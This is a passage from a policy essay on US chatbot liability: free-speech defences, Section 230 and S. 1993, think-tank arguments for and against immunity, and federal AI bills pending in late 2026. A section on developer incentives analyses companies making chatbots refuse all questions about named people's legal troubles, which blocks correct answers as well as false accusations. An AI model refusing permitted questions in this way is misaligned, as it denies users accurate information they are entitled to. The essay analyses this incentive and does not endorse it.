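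Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together.

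The practical worry behind that criticism is censorship. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Law (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025) that without protection for chatbot output, a government could dictate which political views chatbots may express. Volokh added that juries should not be able to punish an author for portraying suicide sympathetically, as Shakespeare did in *Romeo and Juliet*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, replied that chatbot output comes from statistical correlation and does not communicate anyone's thoughts.

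Branum's point is a good reason to treat the output as speech, but that would not end every lawsuit, because the Constitution does not protect all speech, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in the same article. Defamation law already takes the First Amendment into account, mainly through the actual malice rule, so the defence would add little against Roe. The defence is a greater threat to suits like Garcia's, in which the claimant wants a company to pay for conversations that may have been lawful. In the Florida State University case, the widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

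### The absence of Section 230

The order in Garcia contains no Section 230 defence, although some accounts say that the judge rejected one. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the suit, said that Character.AI had not claimed one. The statute is also absent from Adams's opinion in Starbuck and from the Walters arguments that Haynes Boone lists. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (April 2026) described courts deciding early generative AI cases under ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230.

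Google did not use Section 230 to seek dismissal of Starbuck's suit. Furlong takes this to mean that the company recognises the defence is probably invalid for chatbots. Its lawyers are unlikely to have forgotten the defence, since Google had relied on it all the way to the Supreme Court in Gonzalez. In October 2025 the Delaware court that later heard Starbuck's case also applied Section 230 to a suit against Snap, Apple and Verizon, barring even the negligence and design claims because a user had created all the content. Goldman quotes the ruling in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*.

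The silence does suggest that companies think the defence is weak for text their own models write, but they may have other reasons for leaving it out. A company that expects to win on fault or damages has little reason to risk an unfavourable precedent on immunity. The defence is also hard to combine with a free speech claim, because a company that calls the answers its own expression can hardly say that someone else provided them. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies emphasised its users' right to listen partly to avoid saying who the publisher was. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling has also made the defence less useful, because a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial court rejects it (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

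Suits in which the defendant never raised Section 230 are weak evidence for the view credited to Barrett about what the statute means, because the courts did not rule on that question. Bouck v. Meta is better evidence because Meta did raise Section 230 and the judge ruled on it, though the case concerned an advertising tool and not a chatbot's answer. The other suits are more relevant to Barrett's call to enforce existing law. Garcia's claims survived a motion to dismiss without any new statute, but Walters recovered nothing even though ChatGPT had accused him of a crime it invented.

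## Whether Congress should deny, grant or leave open the immunity

Claimants have been able to sue chatbot companies without help from Congress, partly because the companies have rarely invoked Section 230. A company could still raise the defence in the next case. Before then, Congress could amend the statute to state that the immunity does not cover generative AI or to extend the immunity to it, or it could leave the question to the courts. Barrett and Hendrix recommended none of these options. The main advocacy papers on the choice respond to Perault, a Senate bill or the general question, and do not mention Barrett.

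### The bill to deny it

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), would end an online service's protection against any civil claim or criminal charge, federal or state, if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It would create no new right to sue, but Jane Roe would no longer have to argue about who provided the accusation.

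Hawley tried to pass the bill on 13 December 2023 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). He agreed that Section 230 is too broad, but said that no committee had considered the bill and that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation. BillTrack50's *US S1993* (2023) lists the bill as dead from 3 January 2025, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it.

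Hawley later took a different approach, introducing the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). That would answer the objection in Garcia that an app is not a product, but it probably wouldn't help Roe much.

*Sorry Sydney*, an essay by the technology policy group Public Knowledge, makes the main economic argument for denying immunity. If AI companies do not pay for the harm their models cause, the victims and the public bear the cost while the companies keep the revenue. Until regulation is more complete, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation) is one of the few checks on reckless releases. The essay therefore argues that the industry should have to justify an exception to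 the ordinary rules.

Public Knowledge was willing to reconsider immunity if the benefits of language models became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. At the time, the essay called ChatGPT mostly "a fun toy". The benefits are much harder to doubt now, so the case for denying immunity depends more on whether frivolous lawsuits are holding them back.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants a statute for a different reason. He thinks the 1996 text already denies the immunity, but he warned the Senate that "textually plain answers do not always survive contact with courts". He wants Congress to act before judges extend the protection as they did after Zeran. So far courts have shown little sign of this, and the judge in Bouck declined to extend it. Carson's worry is still reasonable because no appeals court has settled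 the question.

The bill he recommends goes further than his argument. He attributes it to Hawley and Durbin, but his footnote cites S. 1993. Carson accepts that Section 230 may still protect a platform that only hosts posts its users made with AI tools. S. 1993 could remove that protection if the tools were the platform's own.

### The problem of the translated post

Suppose a social network user writes in Spanish that Roe embezzled from a client, and the network uses a language model to translate the post accurately into English. The network should keep its protection under the material contribution test, because the user supplied the accusation and the model added nothing unlawful.

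S. 1993 would probably remove the network's immunity for the translation. The bill defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A translation model fits that definition, and a suit over the English version involves the network's use of the model. The bill would apply whether or not the model contributed to what makes the post unlawful. The network could therefore be sued over the translation but not over the Spanish original.

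Because the definition depends on what a system can do, the network might lose protection even if the model had written nothing. If the network used the same model only to rank posts or check them against its rules, Roe could argue that this was also a "use" of generative AI. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups raised this objection in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, two days before Hawley tried to pass the bill. They gave autocomplete and spellchecking as further examples. They also noted that a platform cannot reliably tell which posts its users wrote with its own tools, since people copy and save text.

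The groups predicted the worst case, in which almost any website would become liable for virtually everything its users post. A court could decide that a website's spellchecker is not part of the conduct underlying a libel claim, but the website would have to pay to litigate the point.

The letter also identifies a danger in letting the exception cover state law. A Texas bill introduced in 2023 would have allowed civil suits against online services that let residents see material that helps them obtain an abortion. Section 230 would have blocked its enforcement. Under S. 1993, a state could enforce such a law against a site that used generative AI to moderate its users' posts.

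Although Miers now thinks that Section 230 does not cover what chatbots themselves write, she has raised a similar concern about breadth. In Andre Hiroki's account of a panel discussion, she warned that a blanket denial could affect the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by denying protection only for unlawful content that the company's own system added. An accurate translation would stay protected, but an invented accusation would not. Courts already use a similar test, so the main gain would be certainty, and courts would still have to decide the difficult cases.

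### The case for granting it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agrees that current law probably does not protect what a model writes, and wants Congress to change that. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) proposes protecting content automatically generated using "information provided by another information content provider". Without that protection, ITIF predicts, companies will spend money on lawyers instead of innovation, charge for services that used to be free, or not offer generative AI at all.

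The worry about legal costs is well founded. OpenAI won the Walters case, but only sixteen months after the court refused to dismiss it. Immunity might have ended the suit at the start.

ITIF's proposal would do much more than end weak suits early, however. Everything a model writes derives in some sense from training data that other people wrote. If that is enough for immunity, the amendment would protect even an accusation that appears nowhere in the data. ITIF seems to accept this on the grounds that public figures could rarely prove malice and that false statements about private individuals should be rare. But Roe is a private individual who need not prove malice, and however rare cases like hers are, the amendment might leave her with nobody to sue.

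The think tank's argument is stronger where the chatbot accurately summarises somebody else's libel, or where a user deliberately prompts it to produce one. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives an example of the second kind, in which a prompt told ChatGPT to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. The model invented an allergy and labelled it as fiction, but a malicious user could copy the sentence without the label. Congress could protect the company in such cases without protecting accusations that the model invents unprompted.

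The evidence for the predicted harm to innovation is weak. ITIF offers no data. The R Street Institute says that AI companies "could not operate at all" under S. 1993, and notes that the American digital economy accounted for 10.3 percent of GDP and 8 million jobs in 2021. But those figures cover the whole sector, and the article does not estimate how much of it depends on Section 230. The figures are even weaker evidence of how language models would fare without it.

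Since 2023, Congress has not granted the immunity and judges have let several suits proceed, yet companies have kept releasing chatbots and building them into search engines and advertising tools. The industry evidently did not need assured immunity to grow. This does not show that liability is harmless, because nobody knows which products companies decided not to release. It also does not show how the industry would fare under S. 1993, which would expose companies to more suits than the present uncertainty does.

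Small developers have the best claim to special treatment, since a legal bill that Google could easily pay could bankrupt a startup. Perault raised this concern, and Public Knowledge concedes that liability shields can promote competition. It replies that small restaurants also find it harder to defend themselves against food poisoning claims, yet nobody thinks they should be immune. That is a good answer when the claim is valid, but a startup that has done nothing wrong still has to pay its lawyers. Congress could help such startups without blocking Roe's claim by making it easier to dismiss weak suits or recover legal fees.

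Developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot correct the copies that other people run, and often do not know how those people use them. Goldman's warning about component manufacturers applies especially to these developers, because claimants could sue them over products they have never seen. That is a reason to limit liability for other companies' products, but it does not justify an immunity for a company that runs its own chatbot.

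### How liability changes what developers do

Liability can give a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose that checking accusations against court records would cost a company $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of harm to people like Roe. If the company is immune, checking saves it nothing in damages, so it will check only to protect its reputation or keep its customers. If it has to pay for the harm, checking saves it a net $2 million a year.

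The incentive is weaker if victims rarely win. If fault is so hard to prove that victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the company expects to pay $300,000, and the check would cost the company more than it saves. Removing the immunity may therefore change developers' behaviour less than either side expects.

The company could also, more cheaply, make the chatbot refuse every question about a named person's legal troubles. That would prevent false accusations, but it would also stop the chatbot from giving correct answers about a politician's fraud conviction. The company pays for harmful answers but captures only part of the value of useful ones, so refusing may be its best choice even when the public is worse off. Refusal is most attractive when precautions are expensive and the company cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable care. Strict liability makes the problem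 worse. When expected damages and legal fees exceed what a feature earns, the company will withdraw it.

The law should encourage some refusals, such as a chatbot declining to help a teenager plan a suicide, but it is difficult to do so without losing useful answers. Public Knowledge, ITIF and the R Street Institute do not measure how liability affects safety spending or refusals, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

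Carson suggests that Congress could require developers to carry liability insurance so that victims would be compensated, with premiums based on a system's capability and risk. Carson also suggests that Congress could offer some legal protection to developers who pass an independent review. If the reviewers' standards were good, developers would have a clearer idea of how much care is enough, and so less reason to have their systems refuse harmless questions.

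### The case for waiting

EFF, a digital rights group, would leave the question to the courts for now. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* acknowledges a grey area between content that users create and content that a company helps make harmful, but argues that writing a law that protects users' rights would be "exceedingly hard" before courts have worked through real cases. S. 1993 supports this argument, since it appears to be aimed at chatbots but its definition also covers translation.

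Waiting also has drawbacks. Courts can only decide the questions that parties bring them, and AI companies have mostly avoided raising this one. Settlements such as the one in Garcia also leave the law undecided. Appeals courts may eventually disagree, and until they rule, neither claimants nor developers can be sure whether the immunity applies.

American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* suggests a compromise in which Congress passes laws against specific harms, such as deepfakes, while courts and lawmakers work out the general rule. The GUARD Act, a bill of this kind, would make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, and would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator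 Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Since Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, prosecutors could enforce the bill's criminal penalties however courts interpret the immunity, but the bill would not help Roe because it is about minors.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Some senators want to repeal Section 230 entirely. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that a bill by Durbin and Lindsey Graham would end it in two years. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would also repeal it after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The draft would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Repeal would remove any immunity for AI outputs, but it would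 also expose websites to suits over posts their users wrote without AI.

Other proposals would override, or preempt, state AI laws. This could matter more to claimants than Section 230 does, because libel, negligence and product liability are mainly state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies argued in a February letter that broad preemption would repeat the mistake of Section 230. Whether preemption would amount to an immunity depends on its wording. A ban on new state rules for AI developers could leave Roe's libel suit unaffected, but a ban that included ordinary tort law would end it.

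Congress has moved towards narrower limits on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would override only state laws aimed at model development, and only for three years, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Neither proposal seems likely to affect an ordinary libel suit.

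A Senate draft reported in September is harder to assess because it would override state AI laws but also impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its effect on someone like Roe would depend largely on whether private individuals could sue to enforce that duty.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe their plans for AI as unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
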